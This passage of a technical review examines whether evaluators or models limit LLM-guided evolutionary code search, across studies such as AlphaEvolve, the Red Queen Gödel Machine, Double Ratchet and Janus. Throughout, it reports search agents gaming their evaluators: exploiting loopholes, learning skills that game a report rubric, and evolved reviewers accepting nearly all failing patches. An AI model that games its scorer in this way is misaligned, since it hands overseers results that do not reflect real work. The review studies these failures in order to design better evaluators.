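In all three successful functions, a larger boundary total improves the rank, although Bérczi describes the total as a means of discouraging a boundary that grows without progress. Ignoring the total could explain the long stall on the first benchmark. One of the benchmark's shapes, z⁵ + x⁷, is reduced to z⁵ after two steps, and a function that ignores the total would not change during the exactly 28 steps that remain. The published figures do not show which shape caused the stall, so this is only a plausible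 match.

The final function takes the logarithm of a sum that includes the boundary total, so the same increase of 3 has less and less effect. Shortly after step 200, far past the 30-step limit, the rank for z³ + x⁶ + w⁶ goes five steps without improving, which breaks the rule. A different formula would not help, because no whole-number rank can keep improving in a process that never stops. Without a step limit, the second conjecture therefore fails for this shape in the published simulator. The code could differ from the written rules, but applying those rules by hand to the second counterexample reproduces all the ranks that Bérczi reports.

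The repair looks easy, since the simulator could stop as soon as a power of z is the only term left. Much of the result might well hold, because the steps before that point are a real test. For instance, the second counterexample got stuck between steps 4 and 9, when it still had other terms, and the final function handles it. Rerunning the 100 cases with the earlier stop would show how much of the perfect score depends on the clock.

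### The work between runs

The three successful runs took a total of about 54 hours of machine time, not counting the time Bérczi spent redesigning the task. Bérczi reports about ten runs for each combinatorics problem, lasting from a few hours to two days. He found several short runs essential because they let him improve the test sets and scoring, close loopholes, and adjust the search after seeing what it did. He writes that without a smooth score that rewards partial progress, the search tends to stagnate or exploit the evaluator.

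That supports the bottleneck claim, but it is one person's account of his own projects. Bérczi chose the problems, wrote or commissioned the evaluators and judged the results, and Google DeepMind had given him early access to AlphaEvolve. He used language models to help write the evaluators and summarise the runs, and some of those summaries were the starting point for parts of the combinatorics paper. His experience shows that the evaluator needed a lot of work. He did not try a weaker search method with the final evaluator, so we don't know how much the search method mattered after that.

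## Evaluators that change along with the programs

Bérczi stopped his search several times to make the evaluator harder, because a candidate that solves every case cannot score any higher. Other systems change the evaluator during the search. The designer then has to decide what must stay fixed so that "better" means the same thing throughout.

### How a fixed test runs out

Suppose an evaluator tests each candidate on 100 tasks. Early in the search, the candidates' true success rates might average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of each candidate's score is then 5 points, so real differences between candidates account for 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variance in the scores.

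Later, the candidates might average 98%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error is then about 1.4 points, and real differences account for only 34% of the variance in scores. Most of the winner's lead comes from luck, and a flaw that adds two points to a score outweighs most real improvements.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved agents that write research papers and used one fixed language-model reviewer to judge them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so a better writer could not have scored higher. Yet the reviewer in that run matched human decisions on only about 78% of labelled papers.

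A score that is the goal itself, such as the size of a cap set, does not saturate in this way. It stops rising only when the search stalls or reaches the true maximum.

### Sorting networks against evolving tests

In 1990, the computer scientist Danny Hillis used co-evolution, evolving the tests along with the programs. His programs were sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparators. Each comparator checks the values at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The goal was to sort every input with as few comparators as possible.

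Five comparators are enough for four inputs:

(1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3).

A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts any input, so testing those sequences is enough. Without its last comparator, the network above still sorts 12 of the 16 sequences. It fails only on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010, so a badly chosen set of tests could miss the fault.

Hillis evolved networks to sort 16 inputs, which give 65,536 possible test sequences. Testing every network on all of them would have taken too long, and a small random sample misses rare faults. A network that fails on 100 sequences passes 20 random tests about 97% of the time. Hillis therefore evolved a second population made up of small sets of test sequences. A network scored well by sorting the tests it faced, and a set of tests scored well by exposing faults.

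| Source of the 16-input network | Comparators |
|---|---|
| Evolution without co-evolving tests | 65 |
| Evolution with co-evolving tests | 61 |
| Best known, found by Milton Green in 1969 | 60 |

Hillis started the networks with 32 comparators that most of the best known designs share, so the search did not discover the whole network. Nobody has proved that 60 comparators is the minimum.

The evolving tests exposed faults much as solver-generated counterexamples do, although a search for tests can't prove that no fault remains. They also maintained selection pressure on the networks, because once most networks could sort a test, it no longer scored well and tests that exposed other faults replaced it.

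### Cycles, one-sided wins and specialists

Co-evolution can produce constant change without progress. If a search for a rock-paper-scissors player scores each new player only against the latest one, every new player beats its opponent, but the search goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

One side can also win outright. If the tests become so hard that every program fails all of them, the score becomes sparse. Hillis's tests could not become impossible, because a correct network sorts every input, but tests for other tasks can. One remedy is to score a test by how many pairs of programs it separates, meaning that one passes and the other fails, instead of by how many programs fail it. If x of 100 programs fail a test, it separates x(100 − x) pairs, which is 2,500 if half the programs fail and zero if they all do.

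Programs can also specialise against their current opponents and lose abilities that no current opponent tests.

The usual remedy for all three failures is to keep an archive of past opponents. If the archive contains rock, paper and scissors, each player wins once, loses once and draws once against it, so their equal scores show that none is an advance. Past opponents can also restore differences in score when the new ones are too strong, and they penalise programs that have lost earlier abilities.

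*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) tested this remedy in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the system uses a language model to evolve a new warrior against the champions of up to K earlier rounds. All of them fight at once, and the survivors split a fixed amount of credit at each time step. In a battle of four, each warrior gets 1 unit if all of them survive to the end. A warrior that eliminates the other three halfway through gets 0.5 units for the first half and 2 for the second.

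The archive reduced cycles. Kumar and colleagues counted triples of warriors in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and found 77% fewer with K = 10 than with K = 1 across 96 runs.

The evidence on specialisation is more mixed. A separate experiment evolved a different warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Over many rounds of Digital Red Queen, the warriors improved against a benchmark of 317 human-written ones. This happened at every value of K, including K = 1, so the improvement did not require a long archive.

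An archive contains only opponents already used in the search, so Kumar and colleagues needed the human-written warriors to test whether beating those opponents reflected a more general ability.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues released the Red Queen Gödel Machine in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. The system adds evolving evaluators to a search based on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each entry in its archive is an editable program that contains task agents and a meta-agent, as in DGM-Hyperagents, along with evaluators. The meta-agent can also edit the evaluators, but not the code that runs the search and records the scores.

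The system divides a run into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades the work of all the task agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search tests possible replacements for the evaluator on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The examples are papers that people accepted or rejected for paper reviewers, and olympiad proofs with human grades for proof graders.

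At the end of each epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor result takes over, and the current one stays if there is a tie. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability if all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets 0.53, and one that is right on 75 of 100 gets 0.67. The second evaluator wins despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more examples.

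After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old one. It keeps the programs and any scores from ordinary tests. In a control run without deletion, replacing the evaluator barely changed the programs' ranking.

Deleting scores means grading old work again, so the system allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this requires at most

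1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383

repeat gradings, even if every replacement affects every score so far. Allowing a replacement after each evaluation could require about 75 million.

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search that keeps its evaluators fixed. This baseline combines the editable agents of DGM-Hyperagents with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

| Task | Measure | Frozen evaluators | Changing evaluation |
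|---|---|---|---|
| Large software tasks (DeepSWE) | Held-out tasks solved | 21 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| Programming exercises (Polyglot) | Held-out tasks solved | 116 of 166 | 119 of 166 |
| Writing research papers | Average acceptance by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing olympiad proofs | Average grade out of 7 from three automated graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Writing rewards for a robot | Average height reached when jumping | 0.306 m | 0.365 m |

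The coding results are weak evidence for evolving evaluators because the systems differ by two tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot, and each system was run only once per benchmark. On DeepSWE, both searches did improve on the unmodified model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved 68.8% of the tasks at the same low reasoning effort.

The evolved code reviewers probably did not help much by grading patches on DeepSWE. The system replaced its reviewer three times before it produced its best coder. Those three reviewers accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged during the search, so their verdicts were almost useless for telling which patches worked. The coder may have gained from improvements to shared code instead, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed code that both roles used. The coder's gains could also have been luck.

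The gain in paper writing is much larger. Average acceptance rises from 25.7% to 43.7% even when the system's own reviewer is excluded. Another evolved writer, using about as much search as the baseline, reached 38.8% across all four reviewers.

The meaning of these acceptance rates is less clear. One reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers, while another accepted 86% of the same papers, and no human experts read them. The baseline's frozen evaluator also seems to have been the strictest of the four reviewers, which accepted only one of the baseline writer's 100 test papers. Acceptances that rare give a writer little feedback to improve on, so part of the gap may come from a poor choice of fixed evaluator.

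The evolved system's lead over the baseline is smaller on proofs. A hand-built prover averaged 4.07. Without the system's own grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08. The hand-built prover also earned full marks more often, at 55.0% against 48.3%.

The robot experiment changed the tasks instead of evolving an evaluator. The search began with walking on open ground and later added obstacles. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five with fixed tasks. This is encouraging, but five searches per condition are too few to rule out chance.

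### Teaching a reviewer to reject

The search with frozen evaluators produced the most accurate paper reviewer. It agreed with 88% of the human decisions on test papers, compared with 84% for the best reviewer from the Red Queen Gödel Machine. But the reviewer from the frozen search accepted 45% of the human-written papers and between 64% and 86% of the papers from three AI writers.

Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this leniency by adding a term to the reviewer's own fitness function. When a new reviewer took over, the system collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. Later reviewers then scored

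Q = a/2 + b/4 + c/4,

where a is the share of good human papers they accepted, b is the share of bad human papers they rejected, and c is the share of the collected AI papers they rejected. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 1/2, and so does one that rejects everything, so neither shortcut pays.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written test papers and 29% to 31% of the papers from the two evolved writers. Its agreement with human decisions fell to 80%. Nobody established how good the AI papers were, so the similar acceptance rates do not show that the reviewer is right. The designers chose to have the extra term treat every AI paper that the old reviewer accepted as one to reject.

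### A metric grown from ten examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that evolves a metric for tasks that have no reliable one. It builds the metric out of small detectors, each of which checks an agent's output for a particular fault. It favours metrics that agree with a reference set of ten items, and is also guided by consensus on unlabelled outputs. The agent's skills evolve at the same time, and the metric scores them.

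With only ten reference items, a metric that is right 80% of the time has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of matching all of them. If a search tries 100 such metrics and their errors are independent, about 11 will match all ten. Double Ratchet therefore checks its metric against a second, held-out set of reference items.

Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on writing code, database queries and reports. They compared its gains with those of the same skill search when it used the correct answers or, where there were none, the best available scoring rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of those gains on held-out tasks. For example, if the comparison search raised a score from 60 to 70, Double Ratchet would raise it to between 68.8 and 71.

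When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the reference items, the metric collapsed into an empty detector. The agent also learned skills that gamed the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs for which it had a preference.

### Cheap evaluators for expensive tests

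Sometimes a good evaluator exists but is too slow. Testing a battery's charging method on physical cells can take about four days. A common solution is a surrogate evaluator, a fast model that predicts the result of the slow test, but a fixed surrogate can steer the search toward poor candidates.

In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with green fluorescent protein. They trained a surrogate on sequences close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search. As the search moved away from those sequences, the predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

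The Janus system uses a language model to write surrogates as short programs, which can include equations and rules from the relevant science. It fits each surrogate to the results of the resource-intensive tests run so far and judges it mostly by whether its top few choices include the best programs. Errors in ranking the bad programs matter little, because the search would not run those tests on them.

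Surrogates in Janus also gain or lose influence with each new result. A surrogate's weight combines its general score F with its recent record g on similar programs:

(1 − α)F + αg, with α = n/(n + κ),

where n is the number of its recommendations that have received expensive tests. If κ = 5, the recent record counts for half after five results.

A program must pass the resource-intensive test before it can enter the breeding population, so a surrogate's mistake wastes a test but does not give the program offspring. Janus also sends some programs to this test without ranking them first, in case all the surrogates are wrong about the same kind of program.

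Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that evolves only the programs. They counted the expensive tests each needed to reach 99% of that search's final improvement:

| Task | Programs only | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Designing an optical filter | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

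The average saving was 59.1%. When the surrogates could not evolve, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on network queues and from 656% to 430% on the optical filter. Evolving the surrogates therefore seems to help, though there were only three runs per setup. The resource-intensive tests in these experiments were also simulations, which can have their own flaws.

### Who scores the evaluator?

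An evaluator that evolves needs its own fitness function, and evolving that function would require another, and so on without end. This is a valid objection to evolving evaluators if everything evolves. For example, a writer and a reviewer scored only by each other could both do well if the reviewer accepted everything.

All the systems above stop the regress by keeping something fixed.

| System | What evolves | What anchors it |
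|---|---|---|
| Hillis's search | Networks and test inputs | The definition of a sorted list |
| Digital Red Queen | Warriors, which become later opponents | The rules of Core War |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Task agents and evaluators | Human decisions, code tests and the replacement rule |
| Double Ratchet | Skills and metrics | Two sets of reference items |
| Janus | Programs and surrogates | The expensive test |

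Hillis still had to define correct sorting, but he no longer had to choose the test inputs. Janus reduces the number of resource-intensive tests, but people still have to design them, so if the simulator has a loophole, Janus may just find it sooner.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine and Double Ratchet mostly move the problem from writing a rule for a good paper or report to supplying examples that people have already judged. This can be an advantage, because people often recognise good work without being able to define it. A computer can then score an evaluator by counting how often it agrees with the human judgements.

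An evaluator that does well on the labelled examples may still misjudge work the search produces later. On DeepSWE, the last reviewer had the best anchor score and accepted 20.8% of failing patches, far fewer than its predecessors did. But it also accepted only 35.0% of the patches that passed the tests.

Iacob and colleagues, in their July account of the project, call improving an agent "the easy half" and evaluation the hard half. They also acknowledge that the anchor limits what their evaluators can learn. If the system scores evaluators exactly on N labelled examples, each replacement must get at least one more example right, so there can be at most N replacements. Once an evaluator gets all N right, the anchor can no longer measure improvement, just as a fixed test can't after a perfect score, and someone has to supply harder examples or another objective.

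## Finding out whether the fitness function is what limits progress

Iacob and colleagues call evaluation the hard half of improving an agent, and Bérczi's account of his runs is largely about repairing his evaluator. But the part of a project that takes the most work is not always the part that limits the result. To find the part that does, a designer can change only one part of the setup and see whether the final programs get better.

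### One change at a time

Apart from the evaluator, the result may depend on the language model that writes the edits, the information it gets (such as hints in the prompt, a starting program and feedback on earlier attempts), the method of choosing parents and the computing budget. If a better evaluator leads to better programs and a better model does not, the evaluator was the limit, at least for that task.

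Scores from two evaluators are not comparable, so the designer needs a third measure that neither search used. For bin packing, that could be the number of bins that the best rule from each search uses on the same held-out instances. The designer also needs to run each setup several times, because two runs of the same search can produce very different results.

One way to check the evaluator without running a search is to score an answer already known to be good, such as the best construction in the literature or the solution to a smaller case. If a worse answer scores higher, the evaluator is flawed. The score for Erdős's polygon problem had this flaw, since it could rank a regular polygon above a true counterexample.

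The second check is to damage the good answer one edit at a time. The score should get steadily worse. In six-bit parity, it drops from 64 to 32 after one edit and then stays there, so a search working toward the answer gets no improvement in score until its last step. If the evaluator passes both checks and the search still fails, the cause is probably something other than the fitness function.

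### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* is the best record of what this work looks like in practice. Google DeepMind researchers followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve over three months. All were faculty or senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, they worked on problems they chose themselves. The researchers interviewed them again after three or four weeks, collected their messages from a shared discussion channel and logged every experiment. Two researchers separately sorted the transcripts and messages by theme, then compared their results.

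The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 200 each, or more than two a day. They rarely ran just one experiment per problem. The researchers published a timeline of how one participant, whom they consider representative, worked on a problem about matrix connectivity. The participant started with short runs and changes to the setup, and later did runs that lasted several days.

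Gaming was a frequent reason for starting over. Participants often launched an exploratory run, watched what it did and restarted with a modified version. Some revisions closed loopholes, like the list that reported a false length, and others made a sparse score more informative, as in the hyperplane task. One participant said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

This is good evidence that evaluators need repeated revision, but it only weakly supports the claim that they limit the results more than the model does. The findings come mostly from interviews and messages, and the researchers did not measure how much time went into the evaluator, the prompt, the starting program or reading the results. AlphaEvolve provided the model and the search method, while participants supplied a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator, so their effort would have gone into those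 three whichever part limited the results. Participants also had no strict limits on computing, so a shortage of it could hardly have shown up.

All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, which develops AlphaEvolve, and the study evaluates an interface they designed. The study also lists both of Bérczi's papers among the participants' publications, so his account does not independently support it.

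The logs contain the evaluator and starting program for every experiment, so someone could partly answer the question by counting how often each one changed between runs and checking what happened to the results afterwards. The researchers do not report such a count.

### A cheap model, more processors and one hint

Georgiev and colleagues varied the model, the amount of computing and the information provided in separate experiments. For the easy problem in their comparison of models, they used the autocorrelation problem, running the cheap model 50 times and the expensive one 20 times. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. If the two models' calls were of similar length, the cheap model did the same job for 7% to 13% of the price, even with twice as many calls. Beating the earlier record this way cost only a few dollars in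 model calls.

Model strength therefore did not limit progress on that problem, though it did on their harder problem, finding small Nikodym sets. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

The team ran the autocorrelation problem with 2, 5, 10 and 20 processor threads to test the effect of parallel computing. Runs with more threads beat the old record sooner but took more model calls in total, so the extra computing mostly saved time in this test.

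Information had a much larger effect. A finite plane over a field with q elements has q² points. A set of these points is a Nikodym set if every point x of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The task was to make the set as small as possible when q is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points.

The team then repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a small constant times q^(3/2), and eventually several that left out about q^(3/2). For q = 101², the plane has about 104 million points. Ignoring constants, the sets from the first experiment leave out about 94,000 of them, and those from the second leave out about 1,030,000.

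The score rewarded smaller sets in both experiments. The hint contained no construction, but it provided the missing reason to keep looking for something better. Georgiev and colleagues do not say how many runs they made with and without the hint, but a change in the growth rate is much less likely to be due to luck than a small gain in score. On an open problem, however, nobody knows whether such a hint is true.

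They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it than when other people did. An expert may write both a better prompt and a better evaluator, so this result does not show how much each contributed.

### Simple methods with the same setup

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* tests how much the search method matters. It compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. One method asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other produces programs in batches of 20 and shows the model three programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents for new ones.

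All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem. The first simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so another run could reverse some of these results.

The researchers then changed the evaluator for one problem, the uncertainty inequality. It concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values, so a smaller number is a better result. AlphaEvolve's evaluator accepted only functions built from four terms. Within that limit, AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached the same value.

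The new evaluator accepted eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. This improvement was roughly 20 times AlphaEvolve's gain under the old form.

This supports the bottleneck claim if the kind of answer an evaluator accepts counts as part of the evaluator. The quantity being minimised did not change, so the result is little evidence about how to design the scoring rule. It also does not show that the search method never matters. On the kissing number in eleven dimensions, the three methods found only 402, 438 and 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more information, and either could explain the gap.

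The search method made a clear difference in a study of mobile networks. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, searched for programs that divide radio capacity among services. They kept the model, the evaluator and the number of proposed programs fixed. Their scale runs from 0% for a simple baseline to 100% for a reference given the true state of every channel. On held-out tests, independent prompting scored 16.3%, evolution scored 32.1%, and evolution with a supplied starting program scored 51.0%.

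### What better measurement and better advice can do

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* also includes a test that changed how programs were scored and selected but kept the search method the same. The task was to design programs that call a small language model several times to answer math competition questions. The usual evaluator tested each program three times on the same 30 questions. When the researchers tried the winners on the next year's questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every automated search method, but only about 5 points for a simple majority vote over several answers.

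The new questions were probably harder, but that does not explain the larger drop, which came from the evaluator picking programs that had scored well by luck. The researchers retested the most promising programs more often and chose among them by how often each would beat the others, rather than by average score. With this evaluator, the simplest search method found a better program than any the noisy evaluator had selected. That program did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

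Their tests of prompts gave less consistent results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. With that prompt, it found its best known packing in all three runs, compared with one of three with a plain prompt. This suggests that the hints help, but if the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would still split three to one in favour of the standard prompt one time in five.

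The same hints made both simple methods worse, lowering their best totals from 2.632 to 2.626 and from 2.636 to 2.621. The researchers suspect that the prompt was written to prevent the particular mistakes ShinkaEvolve makes. A designer should therefore try more than one kind of advice before concluding that a search has enough information.

### Letting the model run its own experiments

A model can also gather its own information. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let a language model write and run up to ten small experiments before submitting each program for scoring. The control version is identical except that it cannot run experiments. In bin packing, both versions have access to the evaluator's method for generating test instances, but not to the instances themselves.

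They ran each version five times with each of three inexpensive models, allowing up to 90 program submissions per run. The table gives the average number of bins the final rules used beyond a theoretical minimum.

| Model | Without experiments | With experiments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.54% | 3.42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.30% | 4.46% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 5.98% | 3.70% |

Experiments lowered the excess by about 2 points with every model, while the best and worst models in each column differ by only about 1 point. The gains carried over to the benchmark set on which FunSearch's rule used 5.3% more bins than the minimum, where the averages with experiments were 2.9% to 4.1%. Experiments also improved average results on a factory scheduling task, although with one of the models the difference could easily be due to chance.

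Something besides the evaluator must have limited the control version, because the model wrote much better programs with the same evaluator once it could experiment. In one run, the model generated 400 sequences of items and looked at where the standard "best fit" rule wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The model estimated how much space a bin at each fill level would eventually waste, then built a rule that placed items to reduce that estimate. Its first submission cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

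These experiments are partly evaluators that the model wrote for itself. It learned how well a rule packed from the official score, and why from the experiments. So the result fits the view that good feedback is crucial, but people did not have to write all of that feedback.

The two versions also differed in how much computing they used. Experiments multiplied the cost of model calls in bin packing by 2.6 to 11. At equal cost, the version with experiments still led in bin packing with all three models, but not consistently in scheduling. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the control version would catch up if it spent as much in total by making more submissions.

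Another of their tasks shows why it helps to score a known answer first. The goal was to recover an equation for population growth,

dP/dt = P(a + bP + c sin ωt),

from data. The evaluator fitted the constants itself, but its fitting routine settled on the wrong value of ω. The correct form therefore got an error between 0.93 and 0.97, although an exact fit has an error close to zero. Scoring the true equation before the run would have exposed this at once.

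Models that could experiment got around the flaw by trying many values of ω and writing the best one into the equation as a fixed number. Two of their three parallel searches succeeded with their first submission. The first search to succeed without experiments needed 107 submissions. Across 12 such tasks, the version with experiments recovered 11 equations, some with negligible extra terms, and the control recovered six. Each version had only one run per task.

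### A stronger model facing the same proof checker

Outside evolutionary search, a benchmark of open problems isolates the effect of the model fairly well. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with Erdős that models must prove or disprove in Lean. Every model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

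Two solved problems against zero is a small difference, but Astra solved those two in all ten of its attempts at them, including later ones outside the benchmark. With larger budgets and varied setups, it also solved three others, at a cost of more than $300 each. A stronger model and more computing both helped, even though the proof checker gives no partial credit. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October.

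### Signs and tests

| Sign | Likely limit | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| A known good answer scores worse than a bad one | Scoring rule or a bug in the evaluator | Score a few known answers before the run |
| Nearly all candidates have the same score | Sparse score | Damage a known solution step by step and see whether the score falls |
| The score rises, but the winner fails a separate check | Gaming or overfitting | Recheck the top few programs with a second evaluator or held-out instances |
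| The winner's score drops when the same evaluator tests it again | Noise in the evaluator | Retest the top fifth of programs more often |
| Different search methods stop at the same value | The form of answer the evaluator accepts, or the true optimum | Accept a wider class of answers and rerun the simplest method |
| Known answers score correctly, but new programs crash or repeat old ideas | Model | Send the same prompts to a stronger model for a few dozen calls |
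| The search settles on one familiar kind of construction | Information | Add a known bound or one piece of expert advice to the prompt |
| The best score is still improving when the budget runs out | Computing | Extend one run |

The checks on known answers should come first, because they take minutes and a faulty evaluator makes the other comparisons hard to interpret. The signs can also mislead, as AlphaEvolve's Nikodym runs might have looked like a failure of the model before the hint. What limits progress can also change during a project, because once a designer removes one limit, another takes its place.

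### The missing comparison

None of these studies varies both evaluator quality and model strength in a controlled experiment. Peng and colleagues used three models of similar strength with one evaluator per task. Ishibashi and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger model and studied the effect of screening out exploits, but only on one problem with two runs per setup.

The experiment needs at least four setups. The invented success rates below illustrate two possible outcomes, one where the evaluator is the main limit and one where the model is.

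| Setup | If the evaluator is the limit | If the model is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, crude evaluator | 20% | 20% |
| Strong model, crude evaluator | 25% | 60% |
| Weak model, careful evaluator | 60% | 25% |
| Strong model, careful evaluator | 70% | 70% |

All four are necessary because the two changes may interact. With a crude evaluator, a strong model could do worse than a weak one if it is better at finding exploits. A careful evaluator might help only when the model can write programs worth telling apart. Varying a third factor, whether the programs can rewrite their own improver, would test the rest of the bottleneck claim. The hyperagents experiment varied this factor with the scoring fixed, and freezing the meta agent lowered the results.

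Detecting a difference between 25% and 60% four times out of five takes about 28 runs per setup, or 112 runs in total. At $20 a run, that costs about $2,200 per problem. Finding suitable problems is harder, because someone has to judge all the winners by a measure more reliable than either evaluator. Mathematical constructions that can be checked exactly are the obvious choice, but good evaluators are unusually easy to write for them, so the experiment could understate how much the evaluator limits progress on other problems.
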